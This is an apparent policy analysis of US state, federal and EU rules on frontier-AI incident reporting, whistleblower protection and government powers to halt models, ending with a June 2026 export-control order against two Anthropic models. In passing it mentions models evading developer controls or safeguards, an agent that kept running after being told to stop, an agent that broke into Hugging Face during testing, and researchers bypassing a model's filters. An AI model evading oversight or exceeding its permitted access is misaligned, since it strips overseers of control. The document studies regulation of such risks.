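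In all four texts, the 24-hour deadline applies when a developer "discovers" an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act bill, that word suggests more certainty than the 72-hour deadline requires, so a company that had good reason to believe an attack was under way, but had not confirmed it, could arguably wait three days. Legislators could easily fix this by using "reasonable belief" for both deadlines. The 24-hour duty also applies only after a critical safety incident has occurred, so a credible threat of a first attack would not trigger it. Other laws or decency might still lead a company to call the police.

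Moran's bill sets a lower standard than the phrase "knows, or reasonably believes" suggests, because the belief is about what a capability "could" do. A company that saw only about a 13% chance that its model doubles a novice's success, as in the earlier example, might well believe that the model *could* have that effect, even though it would not reasonably believe that the model does. If regulators took "could" literally, they would expect reports on a great many models, so the Commerce Department would have to explain how likely and how large the uplift must be.

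Under the EU's Code, a company must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days if its model caused the disruption or the company reasonably suspects that it did, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains. The disruption must have happened, but the company need not first establish that its model was responsible, which is the hardest question to settle. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, ten days for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's health. Like the FRONTIER Act bill, the Code requires companies to report stolen weights even if no one has been hurt.

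### Reports that do not depend on an incident

California's SB 53 requires large developers to submit quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk "resulting from internal use" of their models. New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act bill all copy this requirement. Under SB 53, a developer can set a different reasonable schedule by notifying the state in writing, but the other three require an official to agree to it.

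These summaries could easily omit a test of whether beginners could misuse a model to make weapons. They cover internal use, which means use by the company itself, such as employees having a model write software or run experiments. The test concerns what customers might do after the model's release. A cautious company might include it anyway, particularly if its staff already had access to the model, but another could reasonably leave it out. Even if the result belonged in a summary, officials might not see it for three months.

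The public report that accompanies a new model is more likely to mention the danger. But a large developer may publish this report on release, so an official might first read about the danger when millions of people can already use the model. A company that finishes testing a model and keeps it for internal use does not have to publish this report.

Companies may also remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. This is reasonable because a precise account of how a model helped with a weapon might itself help an attacker. But the most worrying parts of a report are also the easiest for a company to justify leaving out. California, New York and Illinois require the developer to describe what kind of material it removed and to keep the full version for five years, but the state does not automatically receive that version. The FRONTIER Act bill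 would require the company to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. This is probably the bill's most useful addition to the pre-release rules, because an official could see the weapons evidence without it being made public.

A company that follows the European Code submits a Safety and Security Model Report to the AI Office before it places the model on the market, according to ALLAI. The report covers the model's characteristics, the company's risk assessment and the safeguards it has applied. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets out four steps for the assessment: the company identifies the systemic risks, analyzes each one, decides whether they are acceptable and, if they are not, adds safeguards and starts again. The regulator would therefore learn of a serious finding about weapons risk even if no one had been harmed, and would see why the company thought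 it could still release the model.

Under the Code, a company must also estimate in its safety framework when it will build a model that exceeds the highest level of risk its models have reached so far. It can give a range of dates or a probability, but it must explain its assumptions. It must settle the framework at least two weeks before it places a model on the market. An incident report or a release-day summary would not give American officials a comparable forecast.

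The European approach still depends heavily on the developer's honesty and judgment. The developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the Code does not require it to wait for the AI Office's approval before release. Outside evaluators and the EU's scientific panel can give independent warnings, but the first detailed account will usually come from the developer.

American legislatures could get earlier reports without adopting the whole European system. They could require developers to send a confidential notice within seven days of applying stronger safeguards because they cannot rule out that a model has crossed a weapons threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI both made and announced such decisions in 2025. Officials would not need a new standard of proof, because the developer would already have made the difficult judgment. Some developers might postpone a decision to avoid the notice,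 but the safeguards usually cost much more than a short letter to a regulator.

### The California laboratory, day by day

The company imagined at the beginning gets its worrying trial result on day 0 and plans to release its model on day 21. This example assumes that the company is large enough for every duty to apply, does business in all three states and Europe, and faces all six sets of rules as if all were already in force.

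On day 0, no incident-reporting deadline starts running in California, New York or Illinois, or under the FRONTIER Act bill. Under Moran's bill, however, the company must report by day 7 if the trial gives it reason to believe that its model could materially help people make biological weapons. The staff who think the trial was too small could argue for running a second one first. That would be reasonable if the first result could easily be due to chance, but not if they simply wanted more time.

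Under Europe's Code, the company must also settle its safety framework by day 7, two weeks before the release, though it would normally have done so much earlier. Before day 21, it must complete the full risk assessment and give the AI Office its Model Report.

On day 21, the company releases the model and publishes summaries of the trial for the American states, with any redactions it can justify. Under the FRONTIER Act bill, it would also send the federal government the full version. California's officials might read about the trial in the next quarterly summary, say on day 60, but only if the company treats the trial as an assessment of internal use.

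Now suppose that on day 40 police arrest a customer who has used the model's advice to prepare an attack but has not yet hurt anyone. There is still no critical safety incident in the three states or under the FRONTIER Act bill, and no serious incident in Europe. Moran's bill would require the company to report by day 47 if it learned of the arrest on day 40 and police action alone prevented a serious attack that was reasonably likely to succeed.

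On day 60, another customer carries out an attack that kills four people and seriously injures 70. On day 62, employees find his conversations with the model, which contain detailed help that does not appear in public sources. On day 70, after a review, the company's executives conclude that the model materially contributed to the harm. If the conversations were enough to support a reasonable belief, the deadlines are:

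- **Day 65** in New York and Illinois, and under the FRONTIER Act bill.
- **Day 69** under Moran's bill, if the company has not already reported the capability.
- **Day 72** in Europe, ten days after the company learned that its model may have been involved in the deaths.
- **Day 77 or day 85** in California, depending on whether the company "discovered" the incident when its employees found the conversations or when its executives finished their review.

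If the attacker is still free and likely to strike again, the American laws modeled on SB 53 require a report within 24 hours, which means by day 63 or day 71 on the same two views of discovery. That report could help the police prevent a second attack, but it would come too late to prevent the first, even though the company had learned of the model's ability two months earlier.

### Employees who want to warn the government

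In California, SB 53 protects the biologist who ran the trial from retaliation if she reports to the Attorney General on day 0, provided she has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" of catastrophic harm. The same protection covers reports to a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. It applies even if nobody has been hurt and her belief turns out to be wrong.

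Her employer has no matching duty to tell the Office of Emergency Services about a specific and substantial danger it knows of, so reporting it falls to employees. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* makes this its first criticism of the law. The arrangement is odd because the biologist risks her career by reporting, while the company already has the data, lawyers and outside advisers.

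In the meantime, SB 53 does prohibit the company from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If it told the public that testing had found no meaningful uplift, it would probably break the law, and any employee with reasonable cause to think so could report the violation under California's general whistleblower statute. But the company could stay silent until the release without breaking that rule.

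The biologist's protection is also weaker than it first appears. "Reasonable cause to believe" is a fairly generous standard, but she has to apply it to the casualty and damage figures in the definition of catastrophic risk, so a danger to 49 people would not qualify. The Institute for Law & AI worries that these figures will discourage people from speaking, because nobody can calculate them with confidence for a new kind of risk. New York's general whistleblower law, by comparison, already protects people who report significant harm to even one person, so it matters less that the RAISE Act has no whistleblower section of its own.

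It is unclear who else at the company has the same protection. SB 53 protects employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". This could mean only the team that studies catastrophic risks. It could also include anyone who works on information security, because the whistleblower chapter defines a critical safety incident slightly more broadly and covers the theft of model weights even when it leads only to loss of property. The law does not protect contractors or outside evaluators, although companies often hire them for this kind of testing. If an outside firm had run the trial, its biologists would have no protection under SB 53 for reporting the same result.

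Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to an employee who reports a concern on what they have done about it, and inform their officers and directors every quarter. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the law sets a lower standard of belief for using the channel than for protection against retaliation. An employee who reports an honest suspicion without reasonable cause may have used the channel properly, but if a manager identifies and dismisses her, she may have no claim under that part of the law.

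The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for failing to report an incident. A lawsuit is a greater threat because a judge who finds reasonable cause to believe that the company has retaliated must grant an appropriate injunction, after considering whether the company's conduct would frighten other employees. The injunction stays in force during an appeal.

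Illinois has copied California's main protection and internal channel, and it lets employees go to the state's emergency agency as well as the Attorney General. It left out California's special rules on injunctions and the burden of proof, though Illinois's general Whistleblower Act still applies. Moran's bill contains no whistleblower protections, which is a weakness in a law that would depend on companies to disclose bad news about their own products. In Europe, the Code calls for whistleblower protections, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter still thought existing law was inadequate and urged the AI Office to create a dedicated channel, which it has since done.

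In California, even a protected warning may not lead to any action. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act on a danger if the company has broken no law, and that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behavior.

### Reports filed so far and the fear of too many

As of December 2026, California has not had to publish any figures on the reports it has received. SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' warnings from the state's public records law. Starting 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly account of the incidents it has reviewed, using only anonymized and aggregated information, and the Attorney General must do the same for reports from employees. New York's first account is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. In Europe, the AI Act's confidentiality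 rules protect what companies send to the AI Office under the Code.

Anonymity will be hard to maintain with so few companies. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI could identify only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI counted as large. If a report mentioned one incident, readers could probably guess which company was involved. A report with no incidents would be weak evidence that models are safe, because a company could discover a grave weapons capability in its model and never have an incident to report.

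The American laws define a critical safety incident, but they don't define some of the terms in that definition, such as "loss of control" and "deceptive techniques". One criticism of these reporting laws, that "critical" incident is too vague to guide anyone, is therefore only partly right about the American ones. The state laws require death or injury, so the lack of a definition for "loss of control" will rarely matter under them. The FRONTIER Act bill drops that requirement, so a developer might have to report an AI agent that kept running for 30 seconds after being told to stop. The bill's clause on weights could similarly cover a contractor who opened a file the day after his permission expired.

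The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning" that leads to one of the listed harms. The European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), a draft of guidelines for high-risk AI systems, notes that the Act never defines "incident" itself. This omission is less serious than the vagueness in the FRONTIER Act bill because the listed harms are the main limit on the reporting duty.

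Critics also fear that companies will report far too much, as banks do with suspicious payments. Penalties give companies a reason to over-report. If a report costs $100,000 and a fine could reach $1 million, a company saves money by filing whenever it sees more than a 10% chance of being fined for silence. Under the FRONTIER Act bill, a ten-day delay could cost $10 million, which lowers that threshold to 1%. A company that thinks this way will file long before it reasonably believes that an incident has occurred. But companies also have reasons to stay silent, since a report can attract investigators and lawsuits, and it is hard to predict which pressure will be stronger.

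Doubtful reports usually wouldn't overwhelm an agency, because few companies would be filing them. If 15 developers each sent one every week, the agency would receive 780 a year, which a small expert staff could read. Moran's bill could produce many more, because it covers behavior showing that a model is trying to get around safeguards, except in tests designed to provoke it. If a popular model handled 100 million conversations a day and did this in one of every ten million, its developer would have ten events to report each day. The bill directs the Commerce Department to minimize ambiguity, duplication and undue burden, so the department could perhaps let companies report minor events of the same type together.

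The present laws can burden developers with duplicate reporting. A single attack could require separate reports in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union in the same week that the company is trying to find out what happened. All three states allow a developer to follow a designated federal reporting rule instead, if that rule is at least as strict as their own. New York would still require a copy of each report, and Illinois would also require the federal rule to include comparable outside audits.

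Moran's bill goes furthest to reduce companies' fear of reporting. Nobody could use a company's report as evidence against it in court, and no government could use the information to regulate the company or bring an enforcement action. Officials could still use it to respond to a danger or to enforce the reporting law. The company would also remain liable for the underlying events if someone could prove its liability with information obtained independently of the report. These protections make sense for test results, where the government mainly needs to learn something it would not otherwise know. They are harder to defend after an attack, when victims may have no other way to find out what the company knew. The bill would also require the Secretary of Commerce to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours of receiving any report of an imminent or ongoing risk.

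## Who may halt a model, and on what finding

California's SB 53 gives officials reports but no power to stop a model. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would give the US Secretary of Commerce that power, and an order could last 45 days before any court examined the evidence for it. The European Commission already has a comparable power over models sold in Europe. Anthropic has circulated a rival draft to the House bill that would leave the decision to a federal judge. Both the bill and Anthropic's draft apply only to an "imminent" danger, but the bill defines that word so loosely that it may exclude very little.

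### The outside evaluator's referral

The largest developers would each have to hire an independent verification organization, a licensed private evaluator with access to their models, records and staff. Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the evaluator must alert the Secretary within 72 hours of finding that a model's safeguards are inadequate "in a manner that poses an imminent catastrophic risk". Safeguards are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so the evaluator has to make much the same comparison that the cost-ratio rule requires.

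Section 8 lets the Secretary halt a model on a finding of imminent catastrophic risk, without weighing the model's benefits. It seems backwards to require that comparison for a referral but not for a halt, because a referral does little harm, while a halt takes the benefits away. A court might still expect the Secretary to have considered them.

The Secretary can also act without a referral, for example on an incident report, a tip from an employee or secret intelligence. An order could apply even to a developer too small to need an evaluator, if it had trained a frontier model.

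Evaluators would have some reason to keep quiet. The developer chooses its evaluator and could presumably choose a different one next time. The bill also protects evaluators from lawsuits over losses that result from a catastrophe, unless the victim proves willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. It does not clearly protect them if a developer sues over a false alarm, because no catastrophe has happened. An evaluator unsure whether to refer a model would therefore face more legal risk from referring it than from staying silent. But an evaluator could lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy.

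### From a provisional order to a final one

The Secretary's first step is a provisional order, which requires only a "preliminary determination" that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill does not define that phrase or set an evidentiary standard for it, and it does not require a technical assessment of the model. Normally the company gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first. If the Secretary decides there is no time for this, and explains why in writing, the order takes effect as soon as the company receives it.

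Suppose our California laboratory receives a provisional order on day 0. The latest possible dates are then:

- day 10 for the laboratory to apply for a hearing;
- day 40 for the Secretary to hold the hearing and decide, if the laboratory applied on day 10;
- day 45 for the Secretary to issue a final order, because the provisional one lapses that day;
- day 135 for the final order to lapse, unless the Secretary renews it for up to another 90 days.

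A laboratory can shorten the halt by applying quickly, because the provisional order lapses seven days after the decision on the hearing if that date falls before day 45. If the laboratory applied on day 1 and the Secretary took the full 30 days, the order would end on day 38.

At the hearing, the Secretary must show the company all the information behind the order and demonstrate that "adequate evidence" supports it. The Secretary, or an officer the Secretary appoints, also decides whether the evidence is adequate, so the hearing is not an independent check.

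The bill does not define "adequate evidence", which is not one of the usual standards of proof. Federal contracting rules use the same phrase for suspending a company suspected of fraud. There it means enough information to support a reasonable belief that the misconduct occurred, and the D.C. Circuit has compared it to probable cause. If courts adopted that meaning, the Secretary would need a reasonable belief that a catastrophic risk exists, which is much easier to reach than a reasonable belief that a catastrophe will happen.

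To go further and bar a company from contracts for several years, contracting officials generally need stronger proof, a preponderance of the evidence. The FRONTIER Act bill does not require stronger proof for a final order. It requires a written finding with its factual basis and principal reasons, but does not specify how sure the Secretary must be. The Secretary must prepare a technical assessment only after publishing methods for making one, so a Secretary who never published any would never have to prepare an assessment.

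Each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at the time, but the bill does not limit the number of renewals. If a model earned $40 billion a year, a 45-day suspension would cost its developer about $5 billion in sales, and a 135-day suspension would cost about $15 billion. A longer suspension may also prevent more harm, so the cost-ratio rule does not automatically require stronger proof as the weeks pass. The better reason to require it is that officials, who may understandably have only weak evidence on day 1, have had time to test the model by day 135.

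The Secretary can restrict a model without shutting it down completely. An order can apply only to particular users, purposes or channels of access, or only for as long as a specified safeguard is missing. The Secretary could, for example, stop a company from offering advanced biology help to unvetted customers and leave everything else running. An order would also cover modified versions of the model, and later models trained largely on its output, unless it provided otherwise. It would do little about weights that outsiders had already downloaded, because it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them.

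### What the courts may review

The bill forbids courts to review, suspend or limit an order while it is provisional. They may consider whether it was lawful only after the Secretary has issued a final order. If the Secretary lets the provisional order lapse on day 45 without issuing a final one, no court ever reviews the evidence. A Secretary with a weak case could therefore block a product launch for six weeks without defending the decision to a judge. A second provisional order against similar activity requires materially different facts, so the Secretary could not simply issue the same order again.

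The bill makes an exception for claims that section 8, or the Secretary's authority under the act, violates the Constitution. If a company accepted the law but argued that a particular order violated its right to free speech, its claim would not clearly fit this exception. Judges are reluctant to conclude that Congress has barred courts from hearing constitutional claims altogether, so they might hear the case anyway. Until they did, defying the order could cost the company $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully violated it could face up to ten years in prison.

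The reasons for delaying review support deferential review more than they support no review. A judge who knows nothing about virology might suspend an order too readily, and 45 days is a short time given the harm at stake. Congress could address these concerns by letting a court examine a provisional order from the first day but set it aside only if the Secretary had no reasonable basis for it.

A company could challenge a final order only in the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., with appeals going to the D.C. Circuit. The court would have to set a schedule within ten days, but the model would normally stay suspended in the meantime. The judge could overturn the order only if it was "arbitrary, capricious", an abuse of discretion or contrary to law. Under this common test, the judge decides whether the official considered the relevant evidence and gave a rational explanation, not whether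 the official was right. The court might therefore have to uphold opposite findings from two Secretaries who had both read the inconclusive laboratory trial of 2026.

The bill also applies this test to temporary relief. A judge can ordinarily suspend an official's decision during a lawsuit if the challenger will probably win and would suffer serious harm by waiting. Under section 8, the judge would first have to determine that the order was in fact unlawful, which is hard in the first days of a case.

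The Secretary would have wide discretion to decide whether a model is dangerous, but little to interpret the act's terms, such as "imminent". Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute.

### What "imminent" means

The bill defines an "imminent catastrophic risk" as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office repeats this definition without explaining it. The two adjectives describe the risk, not the harm, and a risk can exist today even if the harm is years away.

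On the literal reading, the Secretary need only find that a catastrophic risk exists now or soon will. If the laboratory's model could guide beginners through making a biological weapon, the risk would exist from the day the model went on sale, if not before, even if an attacker would need two years to make the weapon. The Secretary could halt the model that day. "Imminent" would then exclude only risks that had already passed or that depended on something still far off, such as a model nobody had begun to train.

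Courts usually follow a statute's own definition even when it departs from ordinary speech. They have also read "imminent" this way before. In *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), a dispute over contaminated soil, the Supreme Court read a waste law that applies to an "imminent and substantial endangerment" to require that the threat exist now, though its effects may come later. The unlimited renewals in section 8 also fit this reading, because a threat of immediate disaster does not usually last a year.

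The narrower reading requires the harm itself to be close. It gives "imminent" its everyday sense and fits the section's title, which refers to "emergency orders". The literal reading, under which any existing risk counts as imminent, also makes part of the evaluator's duty redundant. An evaluator must refer a model whose safeguards are inadequate in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, so the drafters evidently thought safeguards could be inadequate without posing one. Under the literal reading, that would rarely happen.

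*Bond v. United States* (2014) is a precedent for this approach too. Prosecutors had used the federal chemical weapons law against a woman who spread irritants on her rival's mailbox and car. Read literally, the statute's broad definition of a chemical weapon covered the irritants. The Supreme Court refused to read it that way, partly because nobody would ordinarily call what she used a chemical weapon. A developer could similarly argue that nobody would call a danger two years away imminent.

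The literal reading is probably somewhat stronger, since the definition is explicit and *Meghrig* is so closely on point. But the sponsors may not have intended either result. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online essay, notes that the bill went from discussion draft to introduction in only seven weeks. The text still shows signs of haste, such as references to lettered subsections in a numbered list of definitions.

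Both readings would cause problems in practice. An attacker needs a model's advice while preparing a weapon, perhaps many months before using it. If preparation takes a year and the advice matters mostly in the first three months, an order in month eleven prevents almost nothing. The narrow reading could work reasonably well against a cyberattack that is days away but would be nearly useless against a slow biological plot. The literal reading avoids this problem by turning an emergency power into a standing one. The Secretary could keep a model off the market for years because of a risk that never became more urgent.

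Congress already has a better definition in its workplace safety law. Under that law, a danger is imminent if it could reasonably be expected to kill or seriously injure someone immediately, or before ordinary enforcement could remove it. For AI, a danger could count as imminent if the last good chance to prevent the harm would pass before slower measures took effect. The biological plot would then qualify while the attacker still needed the model, unless the developer could install an adequate filter in time.

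The definition also limits what the rest of the government may do. Section 8 would be the only way any federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This limit would not apply to an agency that acted on another ground, such as a serious but not imminent risk. A developer that persuaded a court to adopt the narrow reading might therefore defeat the Secretary's order but have less protection from other agencies.

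### Anthropic's draft

In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic was showing members of Congress its draft AEGIS Act. Anthropic confirmed this the same day, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes an early, private draft based on a policy framework Anthropic published in June. In that framework, Anthropic argued that transparency alone was no longer enough, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

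The government could block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk that passes the casualty or damage figure in SB 53. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* lists three permitted sources of the risk: the creation or release of a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model that evades its developer's controls. The list omits chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, all of which the FRONTIER Act bill covers. The government could not use this power to block a model even if the company were certain that the model could guide a beginner through making a chemical weapon.

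Under the draft bill described in Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, only the Commerce Department could act to halt a model. Even after deciding that a model was dangerous, its officials would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend it. Congress made a similar choice for dangerous workplaces, as Justice Stevens noted in the Benzene case.

Going to a judge need not cause much delay. Under the ordinary rules of federal courts, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours and without hearing the other side, though it lasts only 14 days unless the judge extends it. The greater difference from the House bill would be how much proof is required. A judge applying the ordinary rules asks whether the government will probably win the case, while a Secretary making a "preliminary determination" could act on much less proof.

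Both the draft and the House bill would give outside evaluators 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department, but according to CNA, the draft's 72 hours would start later, when the evaluators complete their assessment. If an evaluator found a grave danger in the first week of a six-week assessment, the report might not be due until week seven.

Critics of the draft could fairly object that the casualty and damage figures serve a different purpose in California's SB 53, where they determine what a company must assess and disclose but don't authorize any official to halt a model. A legislature might sensibly leave a risk to 40 people out of a disclosure rule, yet still want someone to be able to stop a model that was helping a terrorist kill 40 people. The objection applies equally to the FRONTIER Act bill, which uses the same figures for its emergency orders.

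Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" and "more than other frontier labs have done", but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act. It is weaker if strength means how easily officials could act. Anthropic also has an interest in the rule, since the government had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. That interest does not make the proposal wrong, and an independent judge is a better safeguard against misuse of the power to halt models than a hearing before the official who issued the order.

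Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic had written in June that states should keep their full authority "absent a strong federal law". The two positions are consistent only if the draft would itself be a strong federal law.

### The European route

The EU's AI Act distinguishes the suspicion needed to start an inquiry from the judgment that ends it. Under Article 90, a scientific panel of independent experts may alert the AI Office when it has "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level. This is a very low standard, but an alert only allows the Commission to use its powers of investigation and does not stop anyone from selling the model.

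The Commission can then demand documents under Article 91. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to evaluate it, and the Commission can require the developer to provide access, including to source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine, so officials depend less on what it chooses to tell them.

Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a company reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" about it. The Commission may also request that the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The article requires serious and substantiated concern only for a request to reduce risk. For a recall, it requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably expect at least as much evidence for a recall as for a milder measure, because EU law requires official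 measures to be proportionate, but the article does not state this.

A company that ignores a request from the Commission can face the same maximum fine as one that fails to report a serious incident. Before making a request, the Commission may open a structured dialogue with the company, and if the company offers adequate commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Article 93 sets no expiry date for a restriction, so a company that wanted one lifted would have to persuade the Commission or challenge the restriction in the EU's courts, where a challenge does not automatically suspend it.

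The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Articles 90 to 93 do not require it to publish an alert or a demand for documents, so an inquiry could be well advanced before outsiders heard of it. The procedure has no counterpart to the provisional order, so it is much better suited to a model whose dangers emerge over months than to an attack expected next week.

### Other triggers for a halt

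The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the House in July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a covered incident, but not on a forecast alone. The department would first have to consult the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have to maintain the ability to shut their systems down, and defying an emergency order could cost them $20 million a day.

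Representative Ted Lieu and a Republican colleague introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But the bill might not have covered that breach, which began in a test of an unreleased model, because it excludes both incidents in structured testing and systems that companies do not offer to others.

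Two other bills would make developers go through the government before release, even with no prior evidence of danger. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require testing by the Department of Energy. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) describes the requirement as testing "and approval", with fines of $1 million a day for deploying a model without complying. It quotes Dean Ball, who had also criticized early biorisk rules, as calling the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI".

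Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a less drastic rule, under which a company may deploy its model if it complies with the program. On that account, the bill would guarantee officials access to the model but not the power to block its deployment, because a company could comply by handing over its model and data even if the tests then went badly.

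The American AI Security Act comes closer to a veto. MeriTalk reports that the National Security Agency would have 30 days to evaluate a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and that release would generally depend on the developer carrying out the agency's recommendations. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. The deadline protects companies from indefinite delay, but an overworked agency could let a dangerous model through by missing it.

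UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that Governor Newsom's administration recommended in November 2026 that California officials also be able to halt a model at once, on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans would lose control. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and the developer could immediately ask a court to suspend the order. "Compelling evidence" has no settled legal meaning, but it suggests a considerably higher standard than a preliminary determination.

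California's legislature would have to approve the plan, and the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, might not stop it from doing so. The bill's July text would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but it does not mention emergency halts in that list. The clause that makes section 8 the only route to a halt applies only to federal officials. A court could still find that a state shutdown power conflicted with the federal scheme.

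None of these bills had become law by the start of December 2026. The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses from January, with 56 Senate seats by Lau and colleagues' count, four short of the 60 usually needed to end debate. President Trump could also veto any bill that passed. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) therefore describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain. Lieu wants a vote on his bill before the current Congress ends on 3 January, when all unpassed bills expire. Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act would leave stricter state laws in place and expand incident reporting, but she had published only a summary, not the bill text.

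### Powers that apply before danger is imminent

The main proposals and the European law divide the work between officials and judges in quite different ways:

| Power | Who decides | Required finding | Duration | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act bill, provisional order | Secretary of Commerce | Preliminary determination of an imminent catastrophic risk | Up to 45 days | A hearing before the Secretary; no court unless a final order follows, apart from some constitutional claims |
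| FRONTIER Act bill, final order | Secretary of Commerce | Written finding of an imminent catastrophic risk | 90 days, renewable on a new finding | Deferential review in one federal court |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A foreseeable, imminent risk from one of three listed sources | Set by the judge | A judge decides before the halt begins |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | A restriction is "necessary and appropriate" | No fixed limit | EU courts, after the decision |
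| California's proposal | State officials | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or serious risk of lost control | Until the danger has passed | State courts, after the order takes effect |

Of these, only the European law clearly lets officials require better safeguards when a danger is serious but not yet imminent. Under the FRONTIER Act bill, if an evaluator finds that a model's weapons filters are inadequate but no catastrophe is imminent, the developer has 14 days to state in writing what it has done or plans to do about the evaluator's recommendations. The developer can be fined for failing to reply, but the bill does not expressly require it to follow the recommendations.

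The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would then receive the evaluator's opinion of the reply within 30 days of the original report. If the opinion was highly critical, the Under Secretary could demand another assessment. The Attorney General could ask a court to make the company follow its safety framework, but that would help only if the framework already promised an adequate filter. If "imminent" is read narrowly, officials could watch a known danger grow for months.

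Trahan's November proposal to let federal officials order corrections would fill this gap. Such an order needs less evidence than a suspension because it costs less. If a better filter cost $50 million and prevented all of a $1 trillion harm, it would be worthwhile once the probability of that harm exceeded 0.005%, compared with 0.5% for a $5 billion suspension. Officials who could require the filter would also have less reason to stretch the word "imminent" just to be able to act.

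Officials could abuse a power to correct safeguards by redesigning products they disliked, or by demanding one small change after another until a release became impossible. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring them to prove, by a preponderance of the evidence, that a particular safeguard was inadequate. Because there would be no emergency, the company could also have a hearing before someone other than the Secretary, and a court could review the order before it took effect.

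## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

The US government has already forced two frontier models off the market without the powers in these bills. On 12 June 2026, Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, used export control law to require a license before any foreigner could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic shut both models down for everyone, and Lutnick lifted the requirement 18 days later. In his letter, Lutnick did not explain what the danger was or how strong the evidence for it had to be.

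The officials feared cyberattacks, not chemical or biological weapons, but the case still matters for weapons thresholds. Anthropic also relies on filters to restrict Fable 5's help with advanced biology, so the next reported bypass could involve a pathogen. The proposed FRONTIER Act covers cyber and CBRN weapons in the same clause, with the same test for a halt. Lutnick also relied on a legal tool that, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the Commerce Department has regularly used to restrict chip exports to parties in China that may be involved in developing weapons of mass destruction.

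### From the letter to the lifting

Anthropic released both models on 9 June, Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to trusted partners for defensive security work. Within three days, officials learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's filters. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. According to Rasser (2026) in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, relayed the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

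Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, and Gizmodo reports that the company had less than 90 minutes to comply. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story, quotes the main passage, which required Anthropic "until further notice" to apply for an "individually-validated license" before giving any "foreign person" access to either model, anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties.

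A foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, so the order covered some of Anthropic's engineers as well as customers abroad. It did not cover Americans, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and it turned both models off for everyone that night.

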